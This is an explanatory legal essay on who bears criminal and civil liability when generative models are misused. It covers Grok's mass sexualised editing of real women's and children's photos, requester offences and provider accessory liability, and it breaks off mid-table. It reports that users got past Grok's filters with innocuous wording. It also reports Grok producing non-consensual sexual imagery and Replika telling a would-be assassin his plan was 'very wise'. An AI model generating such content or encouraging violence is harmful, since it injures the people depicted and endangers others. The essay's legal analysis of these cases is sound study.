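# Who is to blame when a generative model is misused: the requester, the provider or the model

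## Who takes part when a generative model is used to do harm?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video in answer to a written request, called a prompt. Most people use these models for ordinary work, but some use them for things the law forbids, such as making a sexual picture of a classmate, forging a document or getting instructions for a burglary. Generative misuse means using a generative model to produce content that is unlawful or that helps someone commit an unlawful act.

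Blame is harder to assign with a generative model than with older tools because the user does less of the work. A person who forges a cheque with a pen does all of the forging, but when someone asks an image model for a picture, a company's computers do almost all of the drawing, usually without any employee looking at the request. Legislators and judges worked out most of the law on crime, injury and defective goods before any tool worked that way. Courts and regulators now have to decide how much to blame the person who made the request, how much to blame the companies that supplied the model, and whether it makes sense to blame the model at all.

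### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2023. It also works inside X, Musk's social network. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada traced how Grok's image features grew in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). From March 2025 users could ask a public account on X, @Grok, to generate pictures, and about a month later they could ask it to edit existing ones. A user tagged the account under someone's photograph and described a change, and the altered picture appeared publicly in the same thread. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that kept faces closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's.

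Within days users were asking for pictures of real women and children without their clothes. xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X, say that they began investigating on 28 December and that some users got past the filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

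It is harder to say how many of those images did harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million Grok images made between 29 December and 8 January. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, and 101 that appeared to show children in a sexualised way. From these counts, CCDH estimated totals of about three million sexualised images and about 23,000 that appeared to sexualise children.

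CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images includes any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not examine prompts, so an invented woman in a bikini counts the same as an altered photograph of a real one. The figure for children rests on 101 images, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000. Conger and colleagues counted only women and checked part of their results by hand, and still estimated at least 1.8 million. The three million figure is therefore not a count of unlawful images or of victims, though even a small fraction of it would be a very large number of both.

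On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences" as people who uploaded it. Rediff's *Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will* (2026) reports this alongside an Indian government order to X to remove such material. Musk was replying to a post that likened blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*.

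On 8 January xAI limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers, and it said that by 14 January it had blocked sexualised edits of real people in every version of Grok. The nonprofit AI Forensics found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10%, but that Grok's website and app could still produce full nudity. Abuse on X also continued. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March in which Grok produced an image. In about 3% of them, a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one.

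During these events, on 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the parent of the group that holds both xAI and X Corp. xAI has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### The chain of actors

The requester is the person whose prompt asks for the harmful output. A provider is anyone who supplies the model or a service built on it, either as developer or as deployer. The developer trained the model or last modified it, and the deployer offers it to users through an app or service. One company can be both. xAI, for example, trained Grok and also runs the @Grok account and the standalone app. X Corp. provides the chatbot panel inside X, so it is the deployer of xAI's model there. More companies can be involved. When Grok first produced pictures, in August 2024, the image model came from a third company, and plaintiffs represented by the law firm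 Lieff Cabraser allege that xAI also licenses Grok to other firms' apps.

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set in training) anyone can download and run. Sites that host these files, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, then also take part. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier research that found many models on such sites for depicting real people without their consent.

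The model takes a prompt, and sometimes a photograph, and computes an output. Unless the provider adds a check, nothing in this process establishes whether the woman in the photograph consented. xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that they had no process for obtaining consent.

The victim may never have used the service. Fontana and colleagues classed 80.9% of the people in the images they confirmed as feminine-presenting and nearly a quarter as private individuals, though their automated labels for public role were right only 52% of the time. Afterwards, victims can mostly just complain. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints worked quickly.

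What everyone else can see and do depends mainly on whose computer runs the model.

| Actor | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Chooses the prompt and the source photograph; works within the provider's filters | Also controls the settings, can remove filters and can retrain the model |
| Deployer | Sees accounts, prompts and outputs; controls access, price and filters | Absent, unless someone runs the model as a service for others |
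| Developer | Can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model; sees use if it runs the servers or the deployer shares records | Controls training and licence terms before release; sees no prompts and cannot recall copies |
| Host of weights | No part to play | Sees the files, their descriptions and the uploader's account; can delist a model but not recall copies |
| Victim | Can complain to a company that is able to block the next request | Can complain to whoever publishes the picture |

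A provider that hosts a model can see in great detail how it is misused. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes a suit in which xAI says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to close to 250 arrests during 2026. These figures come from a party to the suit, but the developer of a downloaded model could not compile them.

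### Refusal, logging and friction

Providers have a few basic ways to limit misuse. One is refusal, in which the model, or a filter around it, declines a request or blocks an output. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), looked at 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January and found similar or repeated wording in more than half of them. CIR concluded that a filter on key phrases could have stopped much of the abuse cheaply. However, it had collected the requests by keyword, which makes them look more alike than they were. Two days later, its analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were already using to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

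Research by Fontana and colleagues suggests that filters that check only the words of a request are likely to miss some misuse. Many of the requests they studied were for a shorter hem, a different pose or a costume copied from a second picture. Each looks harmless on its own, so a filter has to check the photograph, the request and the output together to catch it.

Logging means keeping records of prompts, outputs and accounts that someone can review later. Reviewers can use these records to identify users who repeatedly make bad requests, though logging does not stop the first one. Of the 839 users behind Fontana and colleagues' confirmed cases, 170 had more than one case. Those 170 accounted for 56.2% of all the cases, and nine users accounted for a fifth.

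Friction is any step that makes misuse slower, more expensive or traceable, such as an identity check, a payment, a rate limit or a regional block. Pharmacies use it when they keep certain cold medicines behind the counter and ask for identification. Before the episode, xAI already capped queries from people who had not logged in, partly so that a bad actor would have to use an account it could ban. The subscription rule of 8 January also added friction, and people disagreed sharply about it. Critics objected that X had turned abuse into a paid feature. CIR shared the objection but pointed out that a subscriber leaves billing details and cannot easily return under a new name after a ban. CIR added that Grok's own website still required no login, bank card or proof of age at the time.

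All of this is weaker when the requester downloads the model and runs it themselves. The refusals its developer trained into it remain until someone trains them out, but no provider keeps a log of what it is used for. The other remaining obstacles are the skill and hardware needed to run the model.

### Fault and cause

Harm of this kind can lead to a criminal case, a civil case or both. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the victim, or sometimes a public authority, seeks money or a court order to stop the conduct. In the United States, they usually have to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. One jury can therefore acquit someone of a crime while another makes them pay for the same act.

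Much also depends on the defendant's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have drawn on, arranges the possibilities in levels. A person acts with purpose if they want the result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice such a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The lowest level is strict liability, where the defendant's state of mind does not matter. Serious crimes tend to require one of the higher levels, while negligence is enough for many civil claims.

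A requester who asks for a picture of a colleague undressed acts intentionally, which is the most blameworthy state of mind. xAI's state of mind is less obvious, and it changed over time. In its privacy assessment of Grok, the company had recognised that people might use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation. According to the Privacy Commissioner, xAI nevertheless rated the risk of Grok periodically generating sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as "low", given its safeguards. A court could find that rating reasonable, negligent or reckless, depending on how good the safeguards looked at the time. After 28 December the company knew what was happening, and it took more than ten days to bring in its main technical measures. Even so, a provider can know that some users are abusing its service without knowing about a particular request, and its liability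 can depend on which kind of knowledge a rule requires.

An act is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and a harm can have many such causes. Writing the prompt and providing Grok are both factual causes of a picture made with Grok. Some determined requesters would surely have gone elsewhere without Grok, as a provider can point out, but that route took more work. Fontana and colleagues divide it into four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph, generating the image in private, and publishing it somewhere else. @Grok reduced these to a single public reply. The fourteenfold jump in images around New Year suggests that many of the people who joined in would not have gone through all four steps.

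Being a factual cause of harm is not always enough to make someone legally responsible, because another person's later free and informed act can break the chain of causation. In the English case *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had handed another man a syringe of heroin, because the other man chose to inject himself. Civil courts are less likely to excuse the first person when the risk of the later act is what made their conduct careless. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a customer shouting threats cannot avoid liability simply by blaming the customer.

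The argument that the requester's act breaks the causal chain is fairly strong for a downloaded model, since the requester does everything after the download. With @Grok, the provider acted both before and after the requester, because once the user had typed a request, xAI's system made the picture and posted it from an account that xAI operates.

### Requester, provider or model

The pen comparison puts all the blame on the requester. The companies took nearly the same position in Canada, telling the Commissioner that users bear "primary responsibility". In London, xAI did so again, saying in its defence to a lawmaker's claim that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). For the Grok episode, this answer would mean finding and pursuing users one at a time.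 Of the twenty heaviest accounts in its data, CIR could not place four and traced the rest to at least ten countries. Banning repeat requesters would have removed a good part of the abuse that Fontana and colleagues measured, but 669 of their 839 users appear only once.

The case for blaming the provider is that xAI's service produced every one of these pictures, whereas a pen maker is not there when the customer writes. The Privacy Commissioner reasoned similarly that the companies collected the photographs and prompts and ran a tool they had built, as a business, and that robust safeguards before launch could likely have prevented the harm. The companies dispute this, and a finding about who "collects" personal information does not determine who commits a crime or owes damages. Two US attorneys general have since sued Musk's companies, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's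 Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If this view prevailed, xAI and X Corp. could be held responsible even for pictures that users obtained by disguising their requests, and would have to divide that responsibility between themselves.

People blame the model mostly in how they talk. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two young girls in sexualised attire. A few days later it posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Fatimah (2026) reported this as Grok's own words in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. A chatbot can generate an apology as easily as a picture, but it has no money to pay a victim and cannot be imprisoned. If it is retrained, restricted or taken offline, the provider does this and pays for it. The Commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies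 could show that their safeguards worked, but the companies replied that a suspension was not warranted.

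## What crime does the person who makes the request commit?

Asking someone to commit a crime is usually a crime in itself, called solicitation. This charge fits badly when a person asks a chatbot for an unlawful picture, because solicitation requires another person to receive the request. Charging the requester with personally committing the crime, using the model to do it, is simpler and usually works better. That charge requires the act itself to be a crime, and legislatures disagree about which step to punish.

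### Solicitation

Under section 5.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person commits solicitation if they command, encourage or request another person to engage in specific conduct that would be a crime, for the purpose of bringing about that crime. Asking someone to attempt the crime or help with it also counts. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *§ 902. Criminal solicitation* has almost the same wording. The offence is complete as soon as the person asks. LawShelf, a legal education site, gives the example of a man who invites a stranger in the street to help rob a bank and is guilty even though the stranger walks on without a word. Under Hawaii State Legislature's *Part II. Criminal Solicitation*, a request that never reaches the other person is enough if the defendant meant it to reach them.

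A prompt for an unlawful picture is a request for specific conduct, and the requester clearly wants the result, but solicitation requires asking another person, and a model is not a person. The Code defines "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. New York State Senate's *Criminal solicitation in the fifth degree* likewise requires intent "that another person engage in conduct constituting a crime". The person asked need not be someone a court could convict. Section 5.04 of the Code makes it irrelevant that they are "irresponsible", so an adult who asks a six-year-old to steal is guilty of solicitation.

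Since the law can treat a corporation as a person, a prosecutor could argue that someone who prompts Grok is soliciting xAI. This argument seems weak because a company acts through its people, nobody at xAI normally reads the prompt, and the requester probably hopes nobody will. The prosecutor would have a better case against someone who thought they were messaging a human artist but was messaging a bot. In attempt cases, courts generally judge people on the facts as they believed them to be, so this could be attempted solicitation.

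The reasons for punishing solicitation don't apply very well to models either. The classic argument against the offence is that nothing happens unless the person solicited freely decides to commit the crime. The usual reply is that soliciting draws a second person into crime, and that people who cooperate are more dangerous than one person alone. When someone prompts a model, no second person decides anything or is drawn into crime.

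### The requester as principal

The principal is the person whom the law regards as having committed the crime, even if someone else physically carried it out. Suppose a poisoner gives a nurse a syringe and tells her that it contains medicine. If she gives the injection and the patient dies, the poisoner is guilty of murder. Lawyers call this innocent agency. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Code, a person who has the state of mind that the crime requires is accountable for conduct they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in. A treatise chapter, *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, describes this more loosely as using an "innocent instrumentality".

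Read literally, the Code's rule has the same gap as solicitation, since it requires a person, such as the nurse, and the model isn't one. The gap hardly matters here, because Section 2.06(1) makes people guilty of crimes they commit by their own conduct. Someone who flies a drone through a window to take a purse has stolen it by their own conduct, so the drone's innocence is irrelevant. Typing a prompt is likewise the requester's own conduct, and the picture is its result.

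German law leads to the same conclusion. Section 25 of the German Criminal Code covers people who commit an offence themselves and people who commit it through someone else (indirect perpetration). In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) had two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analyse hypothetical cases in which a user generates CSAM, then resolve their disagreements. The experts concluded, without relying on indirect perpetration, that the user is the main offender because the user actively initiates the generation. This is expert opinion on hypothetical cases.

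American prosecutors also treat the person who writes the prompts as the producer of the image, as two federal cases discussed below show.

The requester is a principal only if they have the state of mind that the crime requires. If someone asks for a woman on a beach and the model returns a nude of a recognisable actress, the requester did not intend that picture and has probably committed no crime by receiving it. A person who asks for advice, such as burglary instructions, becomes a principal in a burglary only by going on to attempt or commit one.

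### When the model refuses

If the model refuses, there is no picture, and the possible charge is attempt. Under section 5.01 of the Code, an attempt can consist of a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. One of the Code's examples is "soliciting an innocent agent to engage in conduct constituting an element of the crime". The drafters presumably had people like the nurse in mind, but a refused prompt is very similar, because the requester has already done everything they needed to do. Giving up after the refusal is no defence, since the Code does not treat stopping as voluntary when the reason is that the crime proved harder than expected.

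Proving purpose is harder. A single refused prompt might be a joke or a journalist's test of the filter. Forty rewordings of the same prompt, each sent after a refusal, would be much stronger evidence, if someone has kept them. A refused request for burglary instructions will rarely be enough, because finding out how to do something is usually only preparation.

Whether prosecutors charge attempt or solicitation makes little difference under the Code, since both generally carry the same grade as the completed crime. Elsewhere the choice can matter a lot. Fifth-degree solicitation in New York is only a "violation", which ranks below a crime. In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 does not cover attempts at offences that only a magistrates' court can try. German law is stricter about realistic CSAM. Section 184b of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who "undertakes" to obtain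 it, and undertaking is defined to include attempting, so a refused prompt may already be the full offence.

### Creating, requesting and publishing

Most countries that have legislated on sexual deepfakes of adults began by punishing distribution. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that a smaller but growing number also punish creating or soliciting them. South Korea, whose laws are among the broadest, punishes creating a sexual deepfake with up to seven years in prison and possessing or watching one with up to three. Florida punishes generating or soliciting an altered sexual image of an identifiable person with up to five years. Ireland's offence covers distributing or publishing such images and threatening to do so.

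The US federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 also makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image or "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without consent. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the defendant intended to cause harm or did cause it, and the maximum sentence is two years. Someone who makes such an image of an adult, shows it to nobody and does not threaten to publish it does not violate the Act.

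The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. He harassed at least six women with real and generated nude images, and sent one woman's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years. Little of that can be due to the Act, given its two-year maximum for adult victims. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence gives little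 indication of how courts would punish a person who only published a deepfake.

In England and Wales, a person can commit an offence before sharing an intimate deepfake, by creating or requesting it. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added both offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under section 66E, it is an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film. Section 66F covers intentionally requesting such an image, whether or not anyone makes it. Both offences currently carry up to six months in prison, a fine, or both, and defendants have a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse. In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, Davies-Jones (2026) told a parliamentary committee on 15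 January that the offences would take effect on 6 February 2026.

Section 66F may not cover a prompt typed into a private chat window, even though the word "requesting" suggests that it was written for prompts. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) summarises the offence as one in which harm "starts at the request", but section 66F(4) defines a request as one directed to a particular person or persons, or made available to one or more persons, and a private prompt reaches only software. Prosecutors could reply that English statutes normally count a company as a person, so the user was making a request to the provider. That argument has the same difficulty as the idea of soliciting xAI.

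A public post that tags @Grok falls more easily within the section. Anyone on X can read it, so the user has made the request "available" to people generally, even if it was addressed to a chatbot. On this reading, a request could be an offence when posted in a public thread but not when typed in the private app.

Once the model has produced the image, section 66E is the natural charge. If prompting did not count as creating, neither section would clearly cover a person who makes a deepfake in a private chat, the most obvious case for a deepfake law to cover. Which pictures count as intimate is still open to some argument. The definition includes bodies dressed only in underwear, but it is less clear that it includes bodies in bikinis, which many Grok users asked for.

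The first conviction under section 66E or 66F, if there has been one, seems to have had less publicity than Strahler's. Felicity (2026), in *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice*, reported in late September that police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several Grok cases, including that of the broadcaster Jess Davies. Investigators had trouble tracing anonymous users, getting information from X and pursuing suspects abroad. The New Year images also predate the new offences, so prosecutors are left with section 66B, the older offence of sharing an intimate image. For newer images, Parliament allowed for slow investigations by giving prosecutors up to three years from the offence to bring a case, as long as they do so within six months of having enough evidence.

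### One request, four outcomes

Suppose a man wants a realistic nude picture of an adult colleague, based on her staff photograph, and she has not agreed to it. The table gives the likely offence in each case.

| Outcome | US federal law | Florida | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | None | Possibly an attempt to generate the image | None for a private prompt; probably requesting (section 66F) for a public post |
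| The model makes the picture and he keeps it | None | Generating the image | Creating (section 66E) |
| The model makes the picture and he publishes it | Publishing a digital forgery, if he meant to harm her or did | Generating the image, and possibly possessing it with intent to promote it | Creating, and sharing (section 66B) |
| He commissions it from a human artist | None unless someone publishes it or threatens to | Soliciting the image | Requesting, even if the artist refuses |

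Under federal law, it makes no difference whether a model or an artist makes the picture, because the crime begins with publication or the threat of it. In England, the choice matters most when the request is refused. If the man asks an artist who refuses, he has committed an offence. If he types the same request into a private chatbot and it refuses, he probably hasn't, and he can keep rewording the request without committing one until a version works. One reason to treat the two differently is that asking an artist tells another person about the plan and may bring them into it. But the man's intentions towards his colleague are the same either way, and the chatbot is far more likely to be available late at night.

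If the artist agrees, the artist commits the creation offence and the man commits the requesting offence. If the man asks a model instead, he is the only person who has clearly committed a crime, unless the provider was an accessory.

### Private possession: *United States v. Anderegg*

Laws on sexual images of children are much harsher, and even possessing one is normally a crime. A federal case against a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, tests whether possession is still a crime when no real child appears in the picture. According to the government, he installed the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and used prompts to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. Prosecutors also allege that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring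 them to a minor.

On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Its opinion, in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), rests on three Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents states from punishing people merely for possessing obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for sexual images of real children, because making them involves abuse and a market for them encourages more. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any real child.

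The government argued that generated images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal and sustain the market for real material. It added that investigators can no longer reliably tell generated images from photographs. The Seventh Circuit replied that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. The argument about telling images apart has become stronger since then, and the judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying the 2002 decision to current technology. Two of the three wrote separately that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court.

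The ruling protects Anderegg only for keeping the images at home and does not establish a general right to generate them. The production, distribution and transfer charges all remain, so he could still go to prison for making the pictures. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another appeals court, rejected a similar challenge to a charge of receiving obscene anime images of children. A hosted model sends its pictures to the requester over the internet, so prosecutors could try charging the requester with receiving them.

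The ruling also does not cover altered photographs of real children, which the Supreme Court did not rule on in 2002. Many of the Grok cases involve such photographs. Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that the user xAI sued in July was a South Carolina man whom police had already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found no offence under German law when a user generates artistic, unrealistic images of this kind and does not intend to spread them. Anderegg's images were realistic, so that exception would not have helped him.

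### When the model encourages the user: *R v Chail*

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Earlier that month he had created a companion on the chatbot app Replika and exchanged thousands of messages with it. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot answered, "That's very wise". It later assured him that he could do it. Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, making threats to kill and possessing an offensive weapon. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a psychiatric hospital, followed by five years on extended licence.

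A human friend who sent those messages could have faced charges too. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence in England and Wales to do something capable of encouraging a crime, either intending to encourage it or believing that the crime will happen and that the act will encourage it. Prosecutors use this law against people who post online. 2KBW's *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* describes a man who shared doctored pictures of women he knew and urged members of a forum to harass one of them. His 40-month sentence in July 2026 was partly for encouraging an offence.

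The chatbot's messages could encourage a crime just as a friend's could, but the Act and section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code apply only to a person, and both require a state of mind. A companion app that generates agreeable replies to almost anything may produce "That's very wise" without any purpose of causing the Queen's death, and courts have no established way to find such a purpose in software.

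Replika's encouragement did not excuse Chail, who remained the principal, and it is unclear how much difference it made. He had tried to join the armed forces to get close to the royal family before he used Replika, and the judge found that his homicidal thoughts came before his psychosis. The messages may have strengthened his plan, but they did not give him the idea.

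## When is a provider an accessory to the requester's crime?

An accessory is someone who is liable for helping or encouraging another person's crime. Replika could not be an accessory to Chail's crime because it is software, but a company and the people who run it can be accessories. It is usually easy to show that the provider of a hosted model helped, since the provider's computers produce the picture or the instructions. The provider's state of mind is much harder to prove. American courts usually want evidence that the accessory meant to help with the crime, while less can be enough under English and German law.

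### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, the federal accessory statute, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime is punishable as a principal. The statute does not specify a state of mind, and judges have long disagreed about whether a supplier is an accessory if he sells to a customer knowing that the customer plans a crime. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accessory must take part in the crime and want to bring it about. Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, another appeals court reasoned that knowledge could be enough. It said that a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer plans a murder would hardly escape conviction by showing that he charged the ordinary price.

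The Supreme Court came close to settling this question in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana sale that ended in gunfire, and prosecutors charged him with either using the gun or helping someone else use it. The Court held that an accessory must take an active step to further the crime, intending to facilitate all of it, including the part involving the gun. A person who actively takes part knowing everything the crime will involve has that intent, if they found out early enough to walk away.

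The Court said in a footnote that it was not dealing with people who help only incidentally, such as a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and it expressed no view on whether that owner would be guilty. The provider of a general-purpose model is much more like the shop owner than like Rosemond, so the Court left open whether a provider that knows about misuse and carries on is an accessory.

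Under section 2.06(3) of the Model Penal Code, a person who helps with an offence is an accomplice only if they act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" it. An early draft also covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute, which wrote the Code, rejected that provision. New York has a compromise called criminal facilitation, a separate and usually lesser crime that covers someone who provides the means for a felony while believing it probable that the other person intends a crime.

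Prosecutors who cannot prove knowledge directly sometimes rely on wilful blindness, which the law and policy journal Just Security describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. A provider that switched off its monitoring to avoid finding CSAM would be an obvious candidate. But wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, so the prosecutor must still prove purpose where the law requires it.

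### The morphine seller and the answering service

Two older conspiracy cases show how courts infer purpose from knowledge. Conspiracy also requires an agreement, but the reasoning about suppliers applies to accessories too.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that sold morphine to a small-town doctor in South Carolina who was passing it on illegally. The federal narcotics bureau had told the company that an average doctor needed about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company offered bulk discounts and was eventually sending this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. The Court reasoned that the company had encouraged the sales, and that a seller of a restricted and dangerous drug has more reason to notice where it is going than a seller of ordinary goods such as sugar, which bootleggers also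 buy.

The defendant in *People v. Lauria* (1967) ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes and told police that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. A California appeals court blocked the prosecution. It said that a court can infer purpose from knowledge if the supplier has a stake in the crime, for example by charging criminals more, or if the goods have no legitimate use. It can also do so if the customer buys far more than any lawful use requires, or if illegal customers make up a large part of the business. Lauria's answering service met none of these conditions.

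An app that advertises undressing women in photographs could easily meet two of them, because it has little legitimate use and most of its business may be unlawful. A general chatbot has millions of lawful users and charges people who misuse it the same as everyone else, so a prosecutor would have to look for evidence that the company tried to attract the misuse. Grok is harder to classify. Many of the New Year pictures were sexualised, but nobody has established what share of them was unlawful, and xAI's subscription cost the same whatever the subscriber asked for.

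In *Lauria*, the court also suggested that for serious crimes, knowledge alone might be enough for liability. Its examples included an answering service that keeps serving a customer after learning that he is using it to collect a ransom or distribute heroin. Producing CSAM is at least as serious. On this reasoning, a company whose reviewers find an account making CSAM and leave it open is in real danger of liability. A company that knows only that some unidentified users are getting past its filters, and is trying to stop them, is in a much better position. The court did not need this reasoning to decide the case, though, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

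### Belief is enough in England

The Serious Crime Act 2007, under which a human friend of Chail's could have faced charges, covers assisting a crime as well as encouraging it. Section 44 requires intention, and foreseeing a crime does not by itself count as intending it. Section 45 requires only that the person believes the crime will happen and that their conduct will help. Section 46 covers a person who believes that one or more of several offences will follow but does not know which. A person can be guilty under any of these sections even if no one commits the offence.

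*R v Sadique* (2013) shows that section 46 can apply to the sale of goods with lawful uses. Omar Sadique distributed chemicals such as benzocaine, which drug dealers mix with cocaine to increase its bulk. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. The prosecution only had to prove what he believed would happen, whereas under *Lauria* it would have had to prove what he wanted, and could have used the share of his sales that went to dealers as evidence.

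Read literally, section 45 could apply to almost any large provider, because a company with a hundred million users can be practically certain that someone will use its model for a crime. That result is unlikely for two reasons. Courts may well require a more specific belief than that some user will commit a crime, although no reported case seems to have decided this for a model. The Act also provides a defence for those who prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew of. A provider with good filters would have a strong claim to that defence, whereas the operator of an undressing app would have almost none.

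### The German study of CSAM

German law requires intent from an accessory, but conditional intent is enough. A person has conditional intent if they recognise that a crime may happen and accept it. Someone who recognises the same risk but seriously trusts that no crime will happen is only negligent, and negligently helping to produce CSAM is not an offence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues asked what this rule would mean for people who publish image models. German criminal law does not punish companies, so the person at risk is whoever is legally responsible for the model, whether a company's legal representative, an independent developer or a researcher.

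Two computer scientists wrote a template that follows a model from development and publication to the user's request, the CSAM the model generates, and any later storage or sharing. They listed eleven properties that could vary between cases, such as the model's purpose and its filters. The study's four legal experts then assessed those cases.

In the baseline scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose model that makes realistic pictures, and a user in Germany downloads it and deliberately generates CSAM. The developer applied state-of-the-art safeguards during training but has no control over the model after release, and the terms of use do not mention CSAM. The user would be the principal offender. The developer could be an accessory for having provided access, but only if a court found that the developer acted with intent.

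Safeguards matter most to that finding. The experts thought aiding and abetting unlikely if safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. Missing or outdated safeguards may suggest that the developer consciously accepted the risk. Safeguards have to be current when the user gains access to the model, which happens each time the user sends a request to a hosted model, or when the user downloads a copy. A developer who leaves an old model available for download could therefore face a stricter test each year without doing anything new. This is a particular problem for researchers who deposit models in permanent archives, because they may be unable to update or remove them.

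Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not protect the developer, and the experts thought such terms could even help the prosecution by showing that the developer foresaw the misuse and accepted it. A ban is much better evidence of foresight than of acceptance, since people do not usually forbid things they are content to see happen. The ban would be most damaging to a developer who built nothing to enforce it. Technical expertise can also hurt a developer's defence, because it makes it harder to persuade a court that the developer trusted that nobody would misuse the model.

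If someone else modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to the person who modified it last. The original developer is further from the crime, which makes intent harder to prove, but the experts did not rule out liability for any contributor whose work enabled the misuse.

| Change from the baseline | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|
| The model's stated purposes include nudity | Helps to prove intent; a stated purpose of making CSAM makes intent clear |
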